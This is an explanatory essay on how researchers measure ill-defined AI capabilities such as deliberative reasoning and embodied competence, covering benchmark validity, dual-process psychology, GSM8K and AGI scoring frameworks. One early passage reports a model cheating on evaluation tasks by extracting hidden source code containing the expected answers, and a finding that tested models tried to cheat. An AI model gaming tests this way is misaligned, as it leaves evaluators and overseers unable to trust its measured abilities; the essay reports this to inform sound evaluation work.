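# Measuring progress on ill-defined AI capabilities such as deliberative reasoning and embodiment

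## What are deliberative reasoning and embodied competence, and why are they hard to measure?

Deliberative reasoning is the ability to work through a problem in steps instead of giving the first answer that comes up. Embodied competence is the ability to perceive, plan and act through a physical or simulated body in changing surroundings. AI developers claim progress on both, but neither has an agreed definition, so two people can watch the same system and still disagree about whether it has the ability.

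Anyone can check that x = 5 solves 3x + 7 = 22 by substituting it into the equation. There is no such check for careful reasoning, because a careful reasoner can still be wrong and a guess can be right. Competence in a kitchen also lacks such a check. Before testing a robot, somebody has to decide whether competence includes working in kitchens it has never seen, whether a broken cup counts as a failure, and whether it matters if coffee takes four minutes or forty, and two testers will probably make different decisions.

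### From a score to behaviour in the world

Researchers can directly measure performance on tasks. A task is a piece of work with a stated goal and a rule for deciding whether the system has done it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A capability is the general ability assumed to produce the performance. Researchers can't observe a capability, so they infer it from what a system does, much as psychologists infer intelligence from test answers. Psychologists call this kind of inferred quantity a construct.

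Someone who concludes from a benchmark score that a model "can reason" and will therefore do well at some job assumes that the score reflects what the system did on the tasks, that performance on the tasks reflects the capability, and that the capability carries over to behaviour outside the test. Any one of these assumptions can be false even if the other two are true.

The inference from score to performance can go wrong, even though it looks the safest. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *The Automated Understudy*, an essay hostile to benchmarks in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, recounts the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR published in June 2026. The model had cheated on some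 tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating as failure, about 71 hours when it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The scoring rule alone changed the result by a factor of more than 20, and METR called none of the three figures robust. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat.

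A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and control loop during a test. A model with a calculator, a place to keep notes and the ability to retry often scores higher than the same model without them. Two laboratories can therefore report different scores for the same model without either having made a mistake.

Even when a score is accurate, the system may have completed the tasks in a way that has little to do with the capability being measured. The best-known cause is contamination, the presence of test problems or answers in a model's training data, which can let the model pass by recalling an answer instead of working it out. SWE-bench Verified was the industry's standard coding benchmark until February 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on it. According to Notes from the Circus, OpenAI's audit had found that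 every frontier model it tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original human bug fix or specific wording from the problem. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem and its answer when the testers gave it only the task's ID number.

A clean test set doesn't remove the difficulty. Goyal and Bengio (2020) open *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* by asking whether 100% accuracy on the test set is enough. They worry that machine-learning researchers usually draw test problems from the same distribution as the training problems, so a system that has learned a regularity peculiar to that data will get a perfect score. They contrast the equation relating mass and energy, which holds whatever else changes in the world, with an equation in which a country's GDP is 5% higher each year, plus noise. The GDP equation may fit the record just as well but will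 fail when the economy changes, and a test set taken from the same record can't distinguish the two kinds of knowledge. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the models Goyal and Bengio had in mind, which are long obsolete.

Test results also may not carry over to the real world. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, published in early 2025, quotes David Rein of METR, who thought that benchmark results were reasonable for comparing models with one another but revealed little about real-world performance. In one study the article describes, GPT-4 seemed to outperform physicians at diagnosis, while comparable models did far worse than doctors in tests that mimicked real clinical conditions. Those models are now outdated, but the contrast is still instructive because test problems mostly have known answers, whereas people at work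 often have to find out what the problem is, whether it has a solution, and when to give up on it.

Benchmarks also become less useful when they saturate, meaning that the best systems score so high that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, came out in 2018. A little over a year later, its creators reported that systems had passed non-expert humans on it and released a harder successor. Notes from the Circus points out that they chose the new tasks by filtering out those that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for the models of the day. This is a sensible way to get a useful spread of scores, but it also suggests that the difficulty wasn't based on a theory of language understanding, so saturation didn't show how much understanding the systems had acquired.

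### System 1 and System 2 in psychology

People who want to define what a reasoning benchmark should measure usually turn to psychology. In *Of 2 Minds*, the first chapter of his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast, automatic and nearly effortless. Someone who sees a photograph of an angry woman uses it to recognize at once that she is angry. System 2 takes attention. Someone who works out 17 × 24 uses it to recall a procedure from school, carry it out and keep track of intermediate results until they reach 408. System 2 suffers when attention goes elsewhere, so it would be unwise to attempt this multiplication while turning left into heavy traffic.

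Kahneman (2012), in *Two Systems in the Mind*, called the systems "fictitious characters" and did not think of them as parts of the brain. He apologised for the terminology but kept it because people find it easier to think about agents than about abstract types of process. He also described physical signs of effort: during a hard multiplication, the area of the pupil grows by roughly half and the heart speeds up. These signs give psychologists some indication of effort that doesn't depend on whether the answer was right. Language models lack these physical signs, so researchers who apply the same vocabulary to them have to find a substitute.

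Keith Stanovich and Jonathan Evans, the psychologists who did most to develop the theory, are stricter about it than Kahneman. Stanovich introduced the generic labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999, but by *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) both had dropped them, partly because "system" suggests a single mechanism where there are probably many. They write instead of Type 1 and Type 2 processing, and they separate the features that define each type from those that only tend to accompany it. On their account, Type 2 processing needs working memory, the limited store in which a person holds partial results. It also involves cognitive decoupling, which is reasoning about an imagined situation while keeping it apart from one's beliefs about the actual one. Slowness, seriality, consciousness, rule-following and correct answers are only correlates. Evans had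 already listed some common fallacies about the theory, including the beliefs that Type 2 processing always produces the right answer and that fast processing must be Type 1.

The better evidence for two types of thinking comes from experiments that interfere with one and leave the other alone. Evans and Stanovich describe a set of studies from 1983 in which people judged whether a conclusion followed logically from its premises. Participants accepted valid arguments 89% of the time if the conclusion was believable and 56% if it wasn't. For invalid arguments the rates were 71% and 10%, so both belief and logic affected the answers. Later experimenters gave participants less time, or a second task that occupied working memory. Logical accuracy fell and the influence of belief grew, as the theory predicts when people rely on intuition without reflection. If the changes had only made the problems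 harder, answers should have moved towards guessing instead.

The main criticism is that the features in these long lists don't reliably occur together, as Keren and Schul argued in 2009. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making in AI, repeats the objection, noting that a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer point out that six two-way features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and only two of these would ever occur if the features always went together. Evans and Stanovich accept that the features sometimes separate, but reply that no psychological theory could meet a standard of perfect alignment.

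Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, rejected that reply, arguing that the division into two types lacks empirical support and contradicts established findings. Evans, Stanovich and three colleagues answered that a dual-process theory needs only one feature that divides thinking into two types, not a cluster of features that occur together. In a rejoinder, *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) objected that a feature which correlates with nothing else predicts nothing, and they cited passages in which the same defenders still described Type 2 thinking as slow, effortful and conscious. The rejoinder is strong against the most minimal version of the theory, but it seems weaker against the experiments on belief and logic, where the claim about working memory led to a prediction that proved correct.

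Nobody needs to settle this quarrel in order to learn from it. Neither camp would accept slowness, by itself, as proof of deliberation.

### What AI researchers mean by "System 2"

AI researchers took over the labels and left most of the reservations behind. They also use "System 2" for at least three different things.

One is a list of missing abilities. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, gave a keynote at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019 in which he assigned System 1 to the deep learning of the time and System 2 to the deep learning of the future. What was missing, according to Bengio (2019), in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, included:

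- generalization out of distribution, which means coping with situations unlike the training data
- compositionality, the recombination of familiar concepts in new ways
- a grasp of cause and effect
- better world models, that is, better internal models of how the surroundings work

His example of recombination is escaping from a car by breaking the window with a headrest, which a person can think of without having seen it done. Bengio's abstract for the talk adds reasoning and planning to the list. Two years later, his lecture *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2021) still described generalization beyond the training distribution as what machine learning lacked. Used this way, "System 2" refers to what a system can do, regardless of how long it takes.

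Other researchers use "deliberative reasoning" to mean extra computation before the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classes a model's immediate answers as System 1 and its step-by-step answers as System 2, whether the steps come from a longer prompt or a harness. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on all those before it. Generating more tokens before the answer therefore adds computation, and if those tokens form good intermediate steps, the correct answer becomes more probable. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) likewise describes recent models as moving from System 1 towards System 2. It associates System 2 with more accurate decisions, which comes close to one of the fallacies on Evans's list.

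This usage has odd consequences. *Agentic Large Language Models* also counts tool use as System 2, because tools such as calculators descend from the older, rule-based tradition in AI. By that definition, a model engages System 2 when it hands 17 × 24 to a calculator, even though a person who does the same is avoiding System 2. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) models human intuition as a short chain of generated text and human deliberation as a long one, and notes that it captures the difference between fast and slow by construction. That may be fine in a theory of human behaviour, but it can't be used to test whether a model deliberates, since any long chain of text will count as deliberation whatever it contains.

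The last meaning of deliberative reasoning is writing out intermediate steps. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes slow reasoning models as those that explicitly write out a reasoning trace. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses a "slow thinking" prompt that instructs the model to write a thought section, with reflection and backtracking, and then a solution section. Most models that can follow formatting instructions will produce both sections, but this doesn't show that the solution depends on anything in the thought section.

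A system can easily fit one of these meanings but not another. A program can generate a hundred one-line answers and return the most common one, which takes about a hundred times the computation but involves no written reasoning. Science News raises the possibility that a system with enough computing power could similarly solve a well-known set of visual puzzles by generating every possible answer and picking the one that fits best. This would be slow, expensive, and quite unlike working the puzzle out.

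A model can also write out reasoning steps without having the abilities on Bengio's list. A popular test of human reflection asks for the price of a ball when a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Because the puzzle is famous, a model may well have met it and its solution many times in training, in which case it can write flawless algebra without solving anything new. More reasoning isn't always better, either. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes the problem of "overthinking", in which chains of thought run longer than the problem needs. According to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), which likens high-reasoning settings to System 2, models in those settings remain open to systematic errors, which don't always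 resemble human ones.

Finally, some of the abilities appear without writing. Goyal and Bengio mention crows and their relatives, which reason surprisingly well on the spot despite having no language. Fast judgments can also be skilled, as when a chess master sees a strong move at a glance, which Kahneman classifies as System 1 thinking.

None of this shows how often current models have one of the three without the others. Training a model to write longer chains of reasoning may also make it better at unfamiliar problems, and it would be surprising if the two were unrelated, but the relation has to be tested. A laboratory that reports longer reasoning traces provides information about text and computation. Testing whether the model has the abilities on Bengio's list requires problems that differ from its training data in a known way.

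### The parts of embodied competence

According to Science News, "artificial general intelligence" at first meant a machine that could do anything a human could, including physical tasks such as making a cup of coffee or fixing a car. Robotics then fell behind the rest of computing, and most of the field narrowed the term to tasks a person can do at a computer.

The cup of coffee is still a good example, because it looks like one task and draws on several abilities. Suppose a robot has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never been in. At least five things have to go right:

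- **High-level planning.** The robot needs the steps in a workable order: find a mug, fill the kettle, and only then switch it on.
- **Spatial understanding.** It has to register where things are, what fits where, and what is likely to be behind the cupboard door.
- **Contact-rich manipulation.** In some movements the forces between hand and object decide the outcome, as when someone twists off a tight lid or pushes a plug into a socket.
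- **Whole-body movement.** The robot must walk or roll, reach, carry and keep its balance while it does so.
- **Recovery from error.** When the lid slips, the robot has to detect the slip and do something other than repeat the same motion.

Machines can have almost any of these without the rest. A language model with no body can write a good plan for making coffee. A robot vacuum cleaner can map and navigate a flat but can't pick up a sock. A factory arm can place a part to within a fraction of a millimetre thousands of times a day, but it has no plan beyond the recorded motion, so it will miss the part if someone moves it ten centimetres. A legged robot may be able to cross rubble but have no hand that could open a jar. The same is true of people. A cook with a broken wrist can plan a whole meal but be unable to lift the pan.

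A physical job alternates between the psychologists' two systems, the automatic System 1 and the deliberate System 2, and practice can change which one handles a task. Kahneman assigns judging which of two objects is farther away to System 1, along with driving on an empty road. Parking in a narrow space is System 2, except for garage attendants, who have done it so often that it has become automatic. Walking faster than one's natural pace also takes System 2. Deliberation is therefore not confined to planning, though some robot developers label the planning component of their software "System 2".

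Embodied competence is hard to specify partly because people can't say how they do most of it. Goyal and Bengio observe that most humans first understand physics intuitively. They can name position and velocity but have trouble explaining how these are related in everyday life. Someone writing an algebra test can write down the rules of algebra, but nobody has written down the rules for picking up a wet glass. The difficulty of building machines that can do what people find easy is called Moravec's paradox.

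Scores also depend on whether the tester marks the parts of a task or the finished result. If the tester marks each of the five parts out of 100 and reports the average, a robot with perfect marks for everything except manipulation, where it gets zero, scores 80 even though it can't make a cup of coffee. If the tester marks only the finished cup, the same robot scores zero, and readers can't tell that four of the five parts worked. Both scores are accurate, but the first measures separate skills and the second measures success at the whole task. People reading a headline about "embodied AI" are rarely told which one was measured.

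Test conditions are also harder to keep constant for a robot than for a system solving an equation, because the robot changes its surroundings as it works. If it knocks over a cup, the fallen cup becomes part of the task. Bengio lists ways in which an agent's circumstances can shift away from those of its training, including its own actions, the actions of others, and new places, times, sensors, motors and goals. If a tester holds a few of these fixed, the result applies only to a narrow setting, such as one kitchen. If the tester varies them all, it becomes hard to tell whether a failure came from the robot or from an unusually difficult arrangement of objects.

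### Turing's substitution

Alan Turing faced the general form of this difficulty in 1950. He began a paper by asking whether machines can think, declined to define the terms, and replaced the question with one he considered closely related and "expressed in relatively unambiguous words" (quoted in Notes from the Circus). In the replacement, the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. One can count how often the interrogator gets it wrong.

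The typed messages in Turing's game also excluded physical abilities, which he wanted to separate from intellectual ones. A machine could therefore do well at the game without being able to do physical tasks such as kitchen work.

Notes from the Circus argues that benchmark designers followed Turing in replacing a question with a test, but forgot he had conceded that the original question was too vague to answer. That seems a fair description of how people often talk about scores. The essay also claims that benchmarks only ever measure agreement with a fixed record of human judgments, which is too strong. People choose the tasks, but whether a program runs or a robot gets the lid off a jar doesn't depend on agreement with anyone's earlier answer.

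Turing's substitution was reasonable and probably unavoidable, since nobody can run an experiment on an undefined word. He thought the new question was closely related to the old one, but a machine's success at his game doesn't establish how well it would do the other things people wanted a thinking machine for. The same goes for a model that tops a reasoning benchmark and a robot that opens every jar in the laboratory. Neither result shows whether improvement on the precise task comes with improvement on the vague ability that made people care about the task.

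## How is a vague capability turned into a test, and how is the test validated?

Benchmark designers repeat Turing's substitution whenever they turn a word like "reasoning" into a set of questions. Doing this well takes five steps: define the capability, split it into parts, choose tasks, choose a scoring rule, and collect evidence that the score means what the designers claim. GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems that Karl Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021, is a good example because its problems are simple and many developers have used them.

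Here is an invented problem in the same style. A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 3. How many bags does she fill? The solver has to work out that there are 48 rolls, that 18 are left, and that they fill 6 bags.

### From "reasoning" to a score

The capability GSM8K is meant to test is already defined a little loosely. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark as a worked example and defines the capability as "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Cobbe and colleagues wrote that their problems were useful for probing the "informal reasoning ability" of language models. The first phrase describes roughly what a person does with the baker's rolls, but the second could also cover judging an alibi or working out why a car won't start, which school maths problems don't test.

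*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. A tester can directly measure a criterion, such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook, but not a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the test result. For example, if a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the claim that it has reached a human expert's level of mathematical reasoning needs more evidence than the claim that it can answer the textbook questions.

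Splitting the capability into parts matters because a wrong answer can have any of several causes. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difficulty of their problems to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the problems also require arithmetic. A model may fail the baker's problem because it overlooks the word "rest", divides before subtracting, or computes 48 − 30 as 28. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill a problem demands, which would help testers trace a low score to its cause.

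Nobody can test a model on every possible word problem, so designers take a sample. Psychologists say a test has content validity when its sample covers every important part of the capability. GSM8K's problem-writers started from a varied set of prompts, and annotators checked the problems before release. Reusing an existing exam takes less work, but the new benchmark keeps the exam's peculiarities. Students sit the AIME, an American maths competition, without calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those problems wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

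GSM8K is scored by exact match. If sᵢ is 1 when the model's final answer to problem i matches the key and 0 when it doesn't, the score on n problems is (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n. This rule is easy to apply and requires no judgment from a marker, but it ignores the intermediate steps, even though the test is meant to measure multi-step reasoning. A model that sets the problem up correctly but makes a mistake in the last subtraction gets 0, while a model that has memorized the answer, or makes two errors that cancel out, gets 1.

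Cobbe and colleagues also worried about arithmetic errors, so they gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would prefer to change the benchmark, so that it asks for an expression such as (4 × 12 − 30)/3 and the scoring program evaluates it. Scores then wouldn't depend on whether a laboratory's harness includes a calculator.

The last step is to gather evidence that the score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this inference as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports a conclusion I only together with some assumptions A. If a model scores 90% on GSM8K, even concluding that it would get about 90% on new problems of the same sort requires assumptions. It is enough that the test problems are independent of the model (so nobody trained it on them), are drawn independently from one population of problems,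 and are numerous. Weaker versions of these assumptions are sometimes enough. For GSM8K, the assumption about training looks doubtful, since models did significantly worse when testers gave them a new set of similar questions.

Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K a generally valid benchmark of school maths, which seems fair. They are less comfortable when people treat it as a measure of "logical reasoning", and they ask for an explanation of how solving maths problems relates to that broader ability.

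### How carefully do designers work?

GSM8K's designers had thought about most of these questions. To find out how common that is, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in a study published in November 2025. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, none later than 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". They then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to remove the clearly irrelevant papers, which left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 and answered a long list of questions about each.

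Reviewers read a random 46 of the papers twice, and the two readings agreed only moderately. The average Brennan–Prediger kappa was 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question, 0.524 means the two readings gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The percentages below are therefore less precise than their decimal places suggest.

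Of the 445 benchmarks, 18.5% targeted reasoning and 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure. The reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested because the term had many possible meanings or no clear one, which leaves about 41% of all the benchmarks with a definition that people in the field broadly accept. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score.

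Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If a model gets 90 of 100 problems right, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so another model's two-point lead could easily be luck. With 1,000 problems, the margin shrinks to about 2 points.

The reviewers found some evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the papers, but they counted generously. A paper could qualify merely by suggesting that its benchmark's design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others said to measure something similar.

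Bean and colleagues turn these findings into eight recommendations for designers:

- define the phenomenon, and measure its parts separately
- control for other skills that affect the score, such as producing a required format
- sample the tasks so that they represent the whole range
- report the limitations of any reused data
- check for contamination and keep some problems secret
- use statistics to compare models
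- analyse the errors
- argue explicitly that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure

Error analysis is probably the most neglected of these when people discuss scores. If models fail a reasoning benchmark because they misread the instructions, the failures reveal a fault in the benchmark, and a later rise in the score may only mean that models have learned to read the instructions. GSM8K's designers published no such analysis, but other researchers later classified the errors.

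The review covers only text and image benchmarks, so it contains no evidence about whether people who test robots do any better. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review.

### What makes a test valid?

Benchmark designers who are asked to justify their tests face a question psychologists have argued about since the 1950s, which is what counts as a justification. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three of the psychologists' answers and asks which best suits language models.

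Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called this web a nomological network. A network for mathematical reasoning might predict that models with high GSM8K scores also do well on other multi-step problems, do fairly well on tests of working memory, and have no particular advantage at recognizing emotions. If the scores fit these predictions, they support both the test and the theory.

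Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. On this view, calling GSM8K valid makes no sense without saying what it is valid for. A high score might justify using a model to check a child's homework but not to check a contract. Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure is to state the inference, list the conditions it depends on, gather evidence for and against each, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

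Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a simpler and stricter standard in 2004. A test measures a capability if the capability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. By that standard, a benchmark that models pass by recalling the answers doesn't measure reasoning, whatever its scores correlate with.

Freiesleben argues for Cronbach and Meehl's account over Borsboom's because nobody knows what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who study the inner workings of models might one day find such an attribute, but so far they have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition. Freiesleben thinks a follower of Borsboom would go too far by concluding that we should stop talking about models' capabilities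 altogether, because the vocabulary helps people describe and predict what models do.

He complains that Messick and Kane explain how to defend a claim about reasoning but give little help in defining it. He notes that Kane himself thought inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a supporting network.

Borsboom objected that relations to other terms can't single out one construct, and that correlations are never enough, however large. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks were sparse because testing the same people on many constructs is difficult, whereas running one more benchmark on the same model is easy. He also argues that if some causal structure lies behind the scores, it should produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is necessary even if it isn't sufficient. The first argument is good for text benchmarks but much weaker for robots, because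 each additional test occupies a machine and usually a person.

Scores that contradict the network are harder to interpret, because the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the benchmark is poor or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible for now, but a researcher who always did so would never discover a mistake in the theory. Researchers could reduce this risk by writing down beforehand which results would count against the theory.

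Designers can borrow from all three accounts. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard Borsboom's and Kane's approaches as complementary, and they use Kane's for comparatively well-specified problems like image classification. The vaguer the capability, the more a designer needs a network to define it. Borsboom's question about causes is still worth asking afterwards, because contamination could raise scores on several related benchmarks at once and leave the expected correlations intact.

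### Telling a capability from a test format

Researchers check a network against data by looking at correlations between test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of two maths benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other (convergent validity). Tests of different capabilities should agree less (discriminant validity). However, two tests can also agree because they share a format, such as multiple choice.

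Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a way of separating the two in 1959. The tester measures at least two capabilities, each in at least two formats, and correlates everything with everything. Suppose that 40 models take four tests, two of mathematical reasoning and two of reading comprehension. **All the numbers in this table are invented.**

| | Maths, multiple choice | Maths, written answer | Reading, multiple choice | Reading, written answer |
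|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, multiple choice | 0.94 | | | |
| Maths, written answer | 0.35 | 0.92 | | |
| Reading, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.95 | |
| Reading, written answer | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

The diagonal gives each test's correlation with a second run of itself. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a paper on ergonomics, lists the usual rules for reading such a table. The correlations on the diagonal should be the highest. The next highest should be between tests of the same capability in different formats, and these should exceed the correlations between tests of different capabilities in the same format.

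Each of these tests gives very consistent results, but the correlations between them are the reverse of what valid tests would show. The two maths tests correlate at only 0.35 and the two reading tests at 0.33, while the two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.85. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, so the multiple-choice maths test shares 72% of its variation with the multiple-choice reading test and 12% with the other maths test. It seems to measure mostly something that multiple-choice tests have in common, perhaps skill at ruling out implausible options. A developer who reported it as a score for mathematical reasoning would be misleading people, possibly without knowing it. Adding more questions or repeating the test wouldn't expose the problem, because the results are already consistent.

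If the tests measured the capabilities, the two maths tests might correlate at 0.80 and the two reading tests at 0.78, while tests that shared only a format might correlate at about 0.45. Some correlation between maths and reading would not be surprising, because word problems involve a lot of reading.

The table doesn't show which format to trust. Written answers may partly measure whether a model follows formatting instructions, and 21.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require structured output that is itself difficult for some models. The method also requires models whose scores differ. If all 40 scored between 97% and 99%, most of the differences would be noise and even two excellent tests would correlate weakly, so a saturated benchmark is hard to validate this way. Newer models may also be better at everything, which would raise all the correlations. To deal with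 this, some researchers use statistical models that extract underlying capabilities from many scores.

Real benchmarks rarely come in such sets. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's logic to 56 existing benchmarks, but because their designers had not varied the format systematically, it can only compare how each benchmark ranks the models. A designer starting from scratch could vary the format with modest extra effort.

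### Two attempts to list the abilities of a general mind

To choose constructs for a network of general ability, many researchers start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which tests the same people tend to do well on. It has three levels: a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction, at the bottom. François Chollet instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

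CHC theory includes bodily abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces the psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities, which includes tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor ones.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapted the theory to machines in October 2025, with McGrew as one of the authors. They define artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Ten components count for 10% each, and people grade a system by giving it tasks for each component. These are the published scores:

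| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

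In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the framework's page, so the 57% total doesn't show how models from late 2026 would score.

On-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems without relying only on learned habits and schemas. It is scored out of ten, with four points for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe), and one each for planning and adaptation. In the adaptation test, the system has to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses. GPT-5 lost two of the four induction points and the adaptation point.

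Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical action on purpose because they wanted to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The closest tasks are a picture question about the path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase and a speed test that involves moving a mouse pointer. A system could therefore score 100% without being able to open a jar. They are open about this, but people who quote the total score may not mention it.

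*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory but uses a very different scoring rule. Its generality score gives equal weight to the average of the cognitive scores and the score for sensing and movement. A model with full marks for every cognitive ability and zero for sensing and movement would get 50%, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would deduct nothing for its inability to move.

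The equal weights also cause problems within the ten components. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system can earn nine points for speed without being able to retain new information between sessions, and he doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They say that a system with a total of 90% but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that borrowing a respected theory doesn't settle the weights or how to combine them, so developers should disclose those choices.

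Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing outputs of any kind), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the basic faculties.

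Burnell and colleagues propose scoring a system on each faculty separately instead of giving it a single total. Testers would give the system a range of secret tasks for each faculty, in varied formats, and give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. If the system has a search engine, the people should have one too. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms. Comparing a system with actual people is better than giving it marks out of ten, but Burnell and colleagues did not apply their method. The profiles they print are of imaginary systems, and they say that good tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are largely lacking.

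DeepMind's framework divides reasoning into five parts: deduction, induction, abduction (finding the best explanation), analogy and mathematical reasoning. Burnell and colleagues add that automatic pattern matching wouldn't normally count as reasoning, but they also say that the framework concerns what a system accomplishes, not how. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a tester who sees only a correct answer can't know whether pattern matching produced it. Tests on altered problems might help, but Burnell and colleagues don't explain how to exclude pattern matching.

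The framework covers physical action in a single line, "motor control", under generation. Burnell and colleagues separate carrying out an action from choosing it, and give the example of a tennis player who knows the right shot but can't hit it. They don't discuss touch in detail. Someone who wanted to test a coffee-making robot would find planning, spatial problem solving and error correction in three different parts of the framework, but very little about physical movements such as twisting a lid.

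Even GSM8K's word problems can be classified under different capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues class word problems as arithmetic, which they put under mathematics rather than reasoning. In DeepMind's framework, they could count as mathematical reasoning or as mathematical problem solving, which belong to different faculties. A higher GSM8K score could therefore count as progress in mathematics, reasoning or problem solving, depending on the framework.

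### Does a human structure fit a machine?

Both lists come from the study of people, and CHC theory describes how abilities vary together from one person to another. Language models have a different origin and make-up, so their abilities need not group in the same way. GPT-5's profile looks unlike any person's, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories.

Freiesleben raises this objection against his own proposal, which uses CHC as the starting network for reasoning. He replies that starting with a mature, well-tested theory is better than starting with nothing, and that a human theory keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to its everyday meaning. He accepts that reasoning may occupy a different place among a model's abilities, in which case researchers should revise the network.

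This is a good reason to use the human list when deciding what to test. If people say that a model reasons, someone should check whether it does what they take that to mean. But the reply doesn't justify assuming that abilities that go together in people also go together in models. An employer who gives an applicant a reasoning test relies on these correlations without noticing, because people who reason well usually have a decent working memory too. With a model, each related ability needs its own test, at least until someone has shown that the same correlations hold.

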